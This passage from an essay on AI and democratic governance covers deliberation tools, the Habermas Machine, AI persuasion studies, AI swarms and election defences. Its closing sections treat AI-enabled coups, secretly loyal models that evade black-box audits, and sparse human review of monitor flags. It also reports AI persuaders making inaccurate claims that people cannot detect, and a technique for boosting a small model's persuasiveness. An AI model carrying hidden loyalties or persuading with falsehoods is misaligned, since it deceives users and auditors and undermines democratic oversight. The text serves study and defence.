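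This protects minorities only if the software finds the right groups. When vTaiwan consulted people about AI regulation, Polis sorted them into five groups. Five is the most Polis can report, so there may have been more. Gelauff analysed 119 conversations containing 6.9 million votes and found that participants had access to fewer than half of the submitted statements. He could not reproduce the groups from the voting data, because the software starts each new calculation from the result of the last one. He recommends that organisers analyse the votes again once a conversation closes.

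Polis participants vote on one another's statements but do not discuss them. The philosopher Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, dismisses much of this work as "engineers' democracy" that produces better surveys instead of deliberation. That is a fair description of Polis, but an assembly can still use a better survey to learn what people outside the room think. Austria's climate assembly did this with five Polis conversations that drew more than 5,000 people.

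### Drafting common ground with the Habermas Machine

Language models can work with people's reasons as well as their votes. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to do this, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

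Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and shows the group the winners. Members vote on these and write criticisms of the one they prefer, and the system uses the criticisms to draft and rank a new set. Finally, members choose between the original statement and the revised one. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

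To see how the rankings produce a compromise, suppose five people rank three drafts, A, B and C. Two rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. Only one person puts B first, but B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so the Schulze method, a voting rule suited to this task, selects B. The method doesn't always favour compromise, though. If three of the five ranked A first, A would win however much the other two disliked it.

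Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system on 5,734 people in Britain, in groups of up to five. Participants rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those human mediators wrote from the same opinions, and more than 56 per cent preferred them, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). This is a modest advantage, since indifference would give 50 per cent, but the machine produced its statements in seconds rather than the minutes human mediators needed. Groups were also less divided afterwards, whereas the 2024 paper found no such change when people simply shared their opinions. Majority and minority opinions influenced the first statements in proportion to their numbers, but minority opinions had a disproportionately large influence on the revised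 ones.

The system ran on Chinchilla, an already dated language model. Today's models write much better, so drafting is unlikely to be the main obstacle now. Work in 2025 and 2026 has turned to other obstacles, starting with whether people will accept an AI mediator at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes an experiment on how people react to learning that a deliberation will use AI, and concludes that some groups can be much less willing to accept it. This would be especially damaging to an assembly about AI, which would lose some of the opinions it most needs if people who distrust the technology stayed away because AI runs the discussion.

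Size is another obstacle. The 2024 experiment showed that the machine works for groups of five, which a human mediator can also handle. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for agreement at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten clusters. This is still a proposal, and they warn that a system rewarded for winning approval might give large groups short, bland statements. It is also hard, they say, to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes some that nobody expressed. People's time is limited too. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI makes the mediator faster, but participants still have to read, write and come back. It explores having AI representatives deliberate in people's place, but this would make the result much less the citizens' own.

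The philosophical objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an argument by Volpe that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. This matters in practice for AI, because nearly everyone could endorse a statement that developers should proceed responsibly, but a regulator needs to know whether to stop a particular model from going on sale. The designers can reply that they can change the rule their system uses to combine rankings, for instance to amplify minority views, but somebody still has to choose the rule, and the choice affects the result.

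### Public input into AI companies' rules

AI companies have tried several of these methods on their own products. Meta worked with Stanford's lab on deliberative polls called community forums. In 2022, about 6,000 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality, and in 2023, about 1,500 people in four countries discussed AI chatbots. Rose (2026), who worked on the programme at Meta, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that it has since become a joint effort by several companies. Meta was free to ignore the forums' advice.

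In 2023, OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme awarded ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. The grants funded experiments and prototypes, and OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the results to be binding.

Anthropic went further and trained a model on principles chosen by the public. Its models learn from a "constitution", a document that sets out the principles they should follow. In 2023 a representative sample of about 1,000 American adults used Polis to propose and vote on principles, which the company turned into an alternative constitution. A model trained on this version showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's own, and was about as capable. Yet Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for its commercial models. It took one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability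 rights, and continued to choose the others itself.

The experiment was still valuable because it showed that a company can turn public opinion into training rules without making the model worse. But these programmes carried no obligation to act on the results. Rose observes that companies and governments treated many early exercises as "nice to have" and kept them apart from their main decisions. The exercises also mostly concerned how an existing model should behave. None gave the public a say in whether a company should build a more powerful one, a decision that the Ash Center's proposal would open to voters.

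### Who chooses the question

An organiser can shape the result of an assembly before anyone arrives. Three of the four questions in Taiwan began with how large platforms should use AI, which presupposed that they should use it. Organisers who use Polis have similar influence, because they write the first statements, decide which new ones to reject and choose whom to invite.

Some methods can reduce this influence. Polis lets participants add statements, and Reber suggests using AI to let the wider public help set an assembly's agenda. Participants can also raise matters that nobody asked them about. In Taiwan, they wondered whether fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules, and how the government could enforce penalties against foreign companies. The objection about agenda-setting remains stronger when a company organises an assembly about itself, because no opposition party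 or rival ministry can raise the questions the company leaves out.

### Whether lotteries take power from voters

In *Politics Without Politicians*, Landemore argues that elections favour the rich and overconfident, and that policy follows the wishes of wealthy people more closely than those of the majority. She wants citizens' assemblies to replace elected politicians rather than advise them. Each assembly would have hundreds of people, chosen by lot and paid to deliberate for long periods, with support from experts and civil servants. Their conclusions might go to a legislature or a referendum, or become law directly.

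The Nation's reviewer objects that this would take power from ordinary voters as well as politicians, and the odds of being chosen support his objection. If a lottery filled 500 seats every year, an American adult would have about one chance in 9,000 of serving over sixty years. Everyone else would be subject to laws made by people they had not chosen and could not dismiss. Defenders of lotteries can answer that a typical voter has almost no chance of deciding an election either, and that a random assembly at least resembles the public. But voters act together, and the prospect of losing millions of votes constantly restrains politicians, while assembly members who cannot stand again face no comparable threat.

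Replacing elections with citizens' assemblies would be a greater loss if advanced AI made most people's labour unnecessary, because the vote would then be one of the few kinds of leverage citizens had left. Randomly selected members would be harder for AI companies to influence in some ways, because they have no campaigns to finance, but they would depend heavily on the experts who briefed them. Putting an assembly's proposals to a referendum avoids the worst of the problem, because voters make the final decision. The case for using assemblies alongside elections is therefore much stronger than the case for replacing them.

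### From recommendation to enforcement

Using assemblies as a supplement brings back the most common complaint about them, that governments ignore the results. In Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, vTaiwan's co-creator Jason Hsu said that no major decision had gone through the platform since 2018 and that legislators did not take it seriously because they did not have to adopt its recommendations. More than 200,000 people had already helped to shape 26 pieces of national legislation through the platform. Madrid's online platform did worse, with only one of 28,000 proposals from residents becoming policy.

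vTaiwan's defenders can point to its success in breaking deadlocks. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* describes how it found agreement on online alcohol sales once the opposing sides saw how much they were willing to concede. This is useful to a government that wants to act and cannot see how, but it does little when a government would prefer not to act.

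The 2024 assembly has a better claim to have changed the law. Audrey Tang, who was digital minister at the time, writes in *Democratization* (2026) that the assembly met in March, the government published drafts in May, and everything passed by July. Tang adds that deepfake advertisements have vanished from Taiwanese social media. Elsewhere Tang has said that more than 85 per cent of participants were happy with the policy package and the rest could live with it.

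The ministry's own, less dramatic account gives results for separate proposals and mentions no vote on a package. About 90 per cent of participants supported heavy fines before they discussed them, so the assembly did not create that support. The ministry says only that the results correspond to a draft law the cabinet had recently proposed. The assembly may have shaped the law, or it may have reassured politicians about something they already planned to do. Such reassurance can still be useful when a government is about to regulate powerful companies.

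Scam advertisements did fall sharply. According to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, detected high-risk investment advertisements dropped from a peak of 77,484 a week in 2024 to about 388 a week in June 2026. Impersonation advertisements fell from 38,139 a week to about 670, so Tang's claim that none remain is a slight exaggeration.

The assembly alone did not bring this about. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of July 2024 put online advertising platforms under government supervision, as Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains. Months later the police still complained that the ministry had not penalised Meta, although Facebook had removed more than 38,000 scam advertisements in the first quarter of 2025. The police said Meta acted only after someone notified it, according to Taiwan News. The ministry imposed its first fine for undisclosed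 advertisers in May 2025, fourteen months after the assembly. The Taipei Times (2025) reported a second fine, of NT$15 million (about $500,000), a few weeks later, and another in August for removing false advertisements too slowly.

The largest of these fines equalled less than two minutes of Meta's worldwide revenue, which suggests that the participants were right to worry about penalties. The fines may still have mattered as a warning of more to come. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, instead credits a programme across several government agencies that included AI detection tools and a website where the public could report scams. The figures are not enough to separate the effects of the law, the fines and the detection tools, let alone isolate what the assembly added.

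The proposal in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) tries to build in enforcement from the start. It calls for a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by developers, research organisations, universities and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would analyse the submissions, test models trained on the chosen constitutions and call the council back if new capabilities made one of them inadequate.

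A company that wanted federal contracts would have to offer models trained on one of the three. Frazier expects few companies to refuse such lucrative business, and thinks large private customers would come to prefer the same models. The scheme improves on the companies' own exercises because ignoring the council would cost them money. It also limits the organisers' control, because citizens could propose a constitution that no developer had put forward.

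The purchasing rule, however, would cover only the models sold to the government. A company could sell different models to other customers, or use its most powerful model internally and never offer it to the government. Frazier also relies on developers' growing ability to make models follow a constitution, but concedes that the experts would not claim to have solved that problem. Finally, an administration that found all three constitutions inconvenient could try to repeal the rule or stop applying it.

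Deliberation can still make enforcement easier to sustain. An agency that becomes unpopular for halting a dangerous AI project will have a stronger defence if a representative group of citizens has already studied the drawbacks and accepted them. An assembly can give a government an informed decision and give the public a good reason to respect it. But the power to inspect a company, fine it or switch off its computers has to come from a law, and officials have to be willing to use it.

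## Protecting public opinion from AI persuasion and fake publics

Assemblies, referendums and elections all depend on what citizens believe and want, and AI can distort this in two ways. It can persuade real people, sometimes with false claims. It can also simulate people who do not exist and so mislead real people about what the public thinks. Electoral rolls stop these invented people from voting, but not from joining the debate beforehand. Removing every fake account would not make chatbots any less persuasive, so the two problems need separate answers.

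### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants in total, that compared AI with people who are good at changing minds. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

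| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive.

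AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speeds and lengths, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants largely could not tell them apart, which suggests that voters can't be relied on to filter out falsehoods themselves.

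In the fourth experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The researchers also found no effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

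Two large studies published in 2025 had already shown that AI conversations change opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a written message by the same model, and more than a third of its effect remained after a month. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and that about 30 per cent of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

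Researchers have made a small, freely available model more persuasive by having a second model score at least 12 possible replies at each turn and choose the best. The small model was then at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models will therefore not keep persuasive AI away from people who want to misuse it.

The other study, by Hause Lin and colleagues in Nature, tested whether AI could change people's choice of candidate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved more than 2,300 Americans by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. By comparison, political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. According to Scientific American, the study also covered about 1,500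 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, where the chatbots moved supporters of the opposing side by up to 10 points. Shifts also reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer voters had firm views about it than about Trump.

### From a paid conversation to an election

The researchers assigned people to conversations at random, so the experiments are good evidence that talking to the AI caused the changes. They are much weaker evidence about elections, because the participants were paid, heard from one side, and reported opinions and intentions instead of casting votes. In The Star's *Studies* (2025), David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, said that about one in 25 American participants and one in ten in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention, but cautioned that intentions are not votes.

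A rough calculation shows what else matters. Let s be the share of voters who have such a conversation, c the share of those who switch to the chatbot's candidate, and k the share of switches that last until polling day. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin between them changes by

2 × s × c × k

Suppose that one in 25 people who talk to a candidate's chatbot switch their vote to that candidate, and that a third of those switches last until the election. If 5 per cent of voters talk to the chatbot, the margin moves by about 0.13 percentage points, which would matter only in an extremely close race. If half of all voters talk to it, the margin moves by 1.3 points, or by 4 points if they talk to it just before voting, when none of the switches have faded. A rival's chatbot could cancel some or all of the effect.

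Reach is therefore at least as important as persuasiveness, and it is hard to obtain. Few people would volunteer to spend fifteen minutes arguing about politics with a campaign's chatbot. But the companies that run general-purpose chatbots already have reach. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to these chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

### Fake publics

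An AI swarm tries to influence people by changing what they think everyone else believes. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science in January 2026, define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories;
- coordinate towards a shared goal while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond;
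- need little human supervision; and
- can work across several platforms.

Older networks of automated accounts (botnets) post nearly the same message many times, which makes them fairly easy to spot. Accounts in an AI swarm could each argue in their own words, spend months winning followers in a particular community, and share whatever wording worked best. People take cues from their peers, so a crowd of apparently independent strangers who agree may persuade them even if its arguments are weak.

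Swarms could also make real opinion less informative. A crowd's average judgement is often accurate because individual errors cancel out, but this works only if the errors are fairly independent. If n people make judgements whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people are worth about ten. Adding nine thousand more hardly helps, because the same influence has pushed them all in the same direction.

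These harms are forecasts, and Schroeder and colleagues describe them as conditional. They also report that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI would remove some of that campaign's limits, such as the cost of human writers, but would not guarantee a larger audience.

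Influence operations already use some features of a swarm. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. Real outlets published some of the stories before OpenAI stopped the operation. The invented journalists had lasting identities, like the agents in a swarm, but human operatives were using a chatbot as a writing tool. That is far less autonomous than thousands of agents coordinating by themselves.

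### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections in November 2026 gave researchers a chance to check the warnings against events. Spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, which cites the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, but the Democrats won by a landslide. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed won despite an advertisement that showed him plotting inside a Trojan horse labelled "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". In KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), a Democratic strategist said that such advertisements may have failed because they were so absurd.

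The Cato Institute, a libertarian think-tank, concluded that AI disinformation is still not disrupting elections and that voters are quite discerning. It did not measure either, and its confidence in voters is hard to reconcile with the persuasion experiments, in which people mostly failed to notice false claims. More independent observers reached similar conclusions about disruption. According to CNA, US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to sway voters, but that these efforts appeared minimal. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X attracted attention mostly from within their own circles.

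Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, studied about 274,000 posts on six campaigns between 31 August and 19 October. About one in nine showed signs of coming from an inauthentic account, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*, which cites the New York Times. Yet posts by real users drew 99.8 per cent of views on X, so apparently few people saw the fake accounts' posts. Cyabra said that real people posing as someone else ran some of the accounts, and it found no evidence that any of this changed votes.

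Academic evidence is thinner. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises a meeting of researchers convened by centres at New York University and Georgetown University. The researchers met a few days before the vote, so they could not assess the result, and Bode and Groome write that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remain.

The midterms are good evidence that AI videos and present-day fake accounts did not overturn a landslide. An effect of a point or two could have gone unnoticed in that landslide and could still decide the next close election. The party that used more AI lost, but it might have lost by more without its AI advertisements. Most of the $187 million went to material for voters to watch, whereas the experiments found conversation more persuasive. Campaigns have reportedly begun to use AI for two-way text conversations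 with voters, but the midterm reviews do not measure their effect.

### Referendums that are easier to launch and to flood

Giving citizens more direct power could make the problem worse. The political scientist David Altman argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that citizens' initiatives, in which people collect signatures to force a vote, act as a safety valve for public anger only where civil society is strong and people can debate the proposal properly.

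Altman expects AI to take over the work that has limited citizen-initiated votes. One person with a chatbot subscription can draft a law fit to survive in court, which used to take a team of lawyers. Software would then identify the most persuadable voters and plan which streets volunteers visit and when. As signatures came in, thousands of fake supporters would celebrate online, and the apparent movement would attract real people. He imagines a European country in 2029 where such a campaign gets a law on mass deportation on the ballot within days, and 58 per cent of voters approve it.

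Signature checks would block part of this, because invented people cannot sign a petition if officials compare the names with the electoral roll. A swarm would then have to win over real voters. A country that lowered the number of signatures required, or allowed people to sign online without a proper check, would remove that obstacle just as AI made the others easier to overcome. But the same tools would also help a small charity that could never afford a lawyer, which is a democratic gain.

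Experiments do not support Altman's further prediction that each voter will receive a personal argument vastly more effective than a general one. In the 2025 Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising the argument added only 0.43 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Altman's real examples of hurried votes, a consultation in Hungary and a referendum in Qatar, are also weak evidence for his fear, because governments organised them. The large shift on the Massachusetts ballot measure is better evidence.

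He proposes a compulsory cooling-off period between the day an initiative qualifies and the day people vote. The persuasion research gives this some support, since most of the effect of a single conversation had disappeared ten months later. But a campaign could talk to voters again the week before the vote, and researchers do not yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. A long cooling-off period would also delay urgent proposals that nobody had manipulated. Cooling-off periods are still worth having, mainly because they give opponents time to organise and journalists time to find out who is paying for the campaign.

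### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Fake publics depend on identities being easy to create, so one defence is to make identities scarce. A trusted body could check once that someone is a real person and issue them a digital credential. With the right cryptography, they could prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are, and the website could allow only one account per credential.

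Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger identity checks one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation harder, but they acknowledge drawbacks. Millions of people online have no identity documents. Biometric checks, such as eye scans, put sensitive data at risk, and thieves can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. The researchers suggest letting verified people post anonymously, which would help, although a dissident may not trust a credential issued by the government she criticises.

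This defence should keep working as AI becomes more persuasive, because it limits the number of accounts rather than what they can say. But a verified person can still let an AI write her posts, or rent out her credential. If renting a credential cost $20, 10,000 accounts would cost $200,000, about 0.1 per cent of the sum spent on AI advertisements for the midterms. The price of renting a credential, including the risk of punishment for lending it, would therefore matter more than how hard it was to forge.

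### Labels and watermarks

Provenance labels tell people where a picture, recording or text came from. Altman wants the law to require a machine-readable watermark in all AI-generated political content and to make platforms display it. He admits that some AI models can already erase such marks. People also cannot rely on AI to spot unlabelled fakes. Ahmed reports that when the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026, most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

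Labels are useful against forgeries, however convincing, because a fake recording of a candidate discussing vote-rigging, for example, does its damage when listeners think it is real. Labels are much less useful against persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found a message was no less persuasive when people saw that AI had written it. The AI in the Nature study changed participants' minds even though, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, they knew in advance that it would try to persuade them.

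Labels can harm honest people too. A record of which device filmed a scene could identify a witness to police violence. If someone's phone is too old to add such a record, people might not believe her genuine footage.

### Detection by platforms

Platforms can look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence, without having to decide which opinions are true. This becomes harder as AI improves, because fake accounts that write differently from one another and post at different times leave fewer traces. Real campaigners also coordinate, so similar behaviour does not prove that accounts are fake.

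Cyabra's figures can be used to illustrate how often a detector might mistake real people for fakes. Cyabra classified about 19,300 of 168,000 accounts as fake. Suppose, for illustration, that this was correct and that a platform's detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 2 per cent of real users. About one in seven flagged accounts would then belong to a real person. If better disguises cut the detection rate to 50 per cent, that share would rise to nearly one in four. Platforms would have to silence more real people for each fake they removed, or let most of the fakes through.

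Platforms also have a reason not to search hard for fake accounts, which inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want compulsory monitoring, public audits and financial penalties, such as shutting rule-breaking platforms out of advertising markets. They warn that a government could abuse these powers to punish platforms selectively.

AI developers can also detect abuse. OpenAI found the Iranian operation because the operatives were using its product, and would have seen nothing if they had run an open model on their own computers. So detection by developers works best against careless or poorly equipped attackers.

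Given the finding about AI's speed, a platform could limit how fast automated accounts write and how long their messages are, which might remove much of their advantage over human experts. But an AI held to human speed was still as persuasive as a coached debater, and a campaign could run a million such AIs. The limit would also make chatbots worse at tasks other than persuasion.

### Small assemblies with verified members

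Meeting in person is the most reliable protection against fake people. An organiser who has checked each member's identity knows that everyone in the room is a real and distinct person, and no advance in AI will change this soon. However, such meetings leave out almost everyone, and those who are invited need time, transport and often childcare. Members give up some privacy to the organisers, but far less than a whole population would under a compulsory identity scheme.

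Verification does not protect assembly members from persuasion, since they go home between sessions and may ask a chatbot about what they have heard. A small assembly is also an easy target, because changing ten minds out of a hundred moves the result by ten points. Organisers can keep members' names secret until the assembly ends, and experts can correct false claims in front of everyone. These precautions work against a campaign that has to find the members first, but not against a biased assistant that members already use every day.

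That assistant is the hardest case for all these defences. It needs no fake accounts or coordination, and its users know that it is AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive systems could choose which positions their models will argue for, and so gain influence even if everyone had equal access to the systems. Vargiu and Nai suggest that regulators require companies to disclose what they trained their models to do, and limit political outreach by AI. Disclosure would help only if outsiders could check it, because users who cannot recognise a false claim are unlikely to notice a slight bias repeated over hundreds of conversations.

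## Checks on the people who command the strongest AI

A company that hides a bias in its chatbot might win some votes for the party it favours. If the same model also directed drones or ran a ministry, a hidden bias could help someone take power without being elected. This is one route to an AI-enabled coup, in which a few people seize power without the human helpers they would otherwise need. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the danger and possible safeguards in detail.

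### Why coups have needed helpers

Military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, a research organisation. Some coups have needed only a few battalions, but even those required many hundreds of willing soldiers, and the rest of the army had to stand aside. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too, so anyone asked to join a plot has good reason to think it will fail.

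Every person who helps with a plot can also expose it. Suppose each helper has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the plot, and they decide independently. A plot that needs 200 helpers then has about a 2 per cent chance of staying secret, while one that needs five has about a 90 per cent chance. Real plotters recruit people they trust, so these figures exaggerate how hard it is to keep a large plot secret, but a plot with fewer helpers still has fewer chances of being exposed.

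Most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, and employees sometimes expose their employers' crimes. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls these restraints "implicit guardrails". Like the implicit pressures in *Gradual Disempowerment*, they disappear once AI replaces those soldiers and employees.

The AI that Forethought has in mind would surpass the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and could control robots that do a soldier's work. In 2025 Forethought reported that many researchers thought this plausible within five or ten years. But in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Patel says that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano is mainly worried about AI that escapes human control, but AI that strong would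 also tempt anyone who could control it.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

A leader could openly insist that AI obey her. Forethought does not expect this by default, since governments and armies will face pressure to make their AI follow the law. But a president who is commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to demand obedience, and in a crisis few people may want to delay a new weapon over a theoretical risk. Designers might train military robots to obey both the law and the president without deciding which takes priority when they conflict. AI loyal to the president could also replace the staff of bodies meant to check the president, such as electoral commissions.

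A model's loyalty can also be hidden. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one deliberately given to a model so that it advances a particular person's or organisation's interests without its users, operators or auditors being told. Forethought thinks company executives are the most likely to do this, especially once AI has replaced the employees who might have noticed. A secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build, and an army that inspected only the finished product might end up using one of them.

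Nobody has shown that a company has deliberately built undisclosed favouritism into an AI model. The closest case is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in July 2025 sometimes looked up Musk's stated views before answering political questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. The case shows what such favouritism looks like, but it is not evidence that anyone planned it.

The last of Forethought's risk factors is exclusive access. Even without AI soldiers, a few people with far better AI than anyone else might outmanoeuvre or overpower their opponents. Rising costs could leave fewer leading developers, and companies will probably withhold their most dangerous systems from the public and perhaps from most of their own staff. A chief executive could still demand to use them unmonitored. Outsiders may not know how far this has gone. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026)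 point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that developers report how much of their research they have delegated to AI only voluntarily, sporadically and by their own measures.

These risks reinforce one another. For example, a company head with sole access to the best research AI could hide an AI system's loyalty to them from auditors who have only weaker tools.

### Rules on legitimate use

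Forethought wants rules under which AI follows the law, never serves the partisan interests of those in office, and refuses to help anyone plant a secret loyalty in an AI system or evade a company's security. Developers would write these rules into the documents they train models to follow, and governments would write them into contracts and statutes. Company policies are easier to adopt than laws, but also easier to drop.

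A single conversation will rarely reveal a breach, because preparing to seize power can look like ordinary lobbying. Forethought therefore recommends that companies log how people use their models and look for patterns across sessions. Models should alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup, and whistleblowers need secure ways to report and protection from retaliation.

But logs are only useful as a check if somebody reads them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of those. That is at most about one in a million of all transcripts, so whether anyone notices a breach already depends almost entirely on how well the monitors work.

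In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense clashed over who should set limits on the department's use of AI. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) recounts that Anthropic refused to sign a contract unless the department promised not to use the company's AI for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, objected to depending on a supplier that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain threat, which could have forced companies such as Amazon and Google to cut ties with it, and Anthropic sued.

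Forethought counts contracts among the more durable protections, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. The dispute suggests that a government can punish the supplier instead. Michael's complaint is also partly fair, since voters did not choose Anthropic to set military policy. Limits that the legislature writes into law would address both problems, because they would be harder to dismiss as one company's preferences and a president could not escape them by changing supplier.

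### AI that refuses unlawful orders

American soldiers and federal employees have a duty to refuse unconstitutional orders, even from the president. In his book chapter *Rapid fire governance*, Fisher proposes the same duty for AI. Under his proposal, it would be unconstitutional to build AI of human level or above that does not respect the Constitution as the courts interpret it, or for the government to use such AI if somebody built it anyway.

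The law is often least clear during a coup, because both sides claim to be acting legally. An AI may not know enough about the situation to judge whether an order is legal. A leader with AI lawyers could produce a persuasive justification for almost any order, and some steps towards a coup may not be illegal. If the designers respond by making the AI very cautious, it will also refuse legitimate orders, which gives commanders a good excuse to remove the restriction.

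Mistakes by AI copies are also more serious than mistakes by soldiers, because copies of one model will mostly make the same decision. If ten thousand soldiers receive an illegal order, each decides whether to obey, and a few hundred refusals may be enough to stop it. The copies might be more dependable than people if their decision is right, but an argument that fools one will probably fool the rest.

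Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on citizens in their own country. Only human soldiers could then deal with a domestic uprising. The rule requires much less legal judgement from the AI, and a breach would be obvious, though perhaps only after the shooting had started. To find problems earlier, developers and armies would have independent teams test the weapons in a wide range of scenarios before deployment. Forethought also wants a human-controlled off-switch that does not rely on the AI's judgement.

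### Audits for hidden loyalties

A secretly loyal AI might pass every such test. Forethought therefore calls for alignment audits, in which investigators look for hidden objectives by examining the model's internal workings, training data, training code and the history of changes to that code. Developers would have to give auditors, preferably independent ones, access to all of this, and governments could make that access a condition of buying the model.

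How much auditors can detect depends heavily on what they can access. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits from outside the model detected very little, whereas checks on the training data worked. *Conflict of Interest*, by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, describes an earlier experiment in which auditors discovered a planted goal only if they had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. Most outside auditors today can only ask the model questions.

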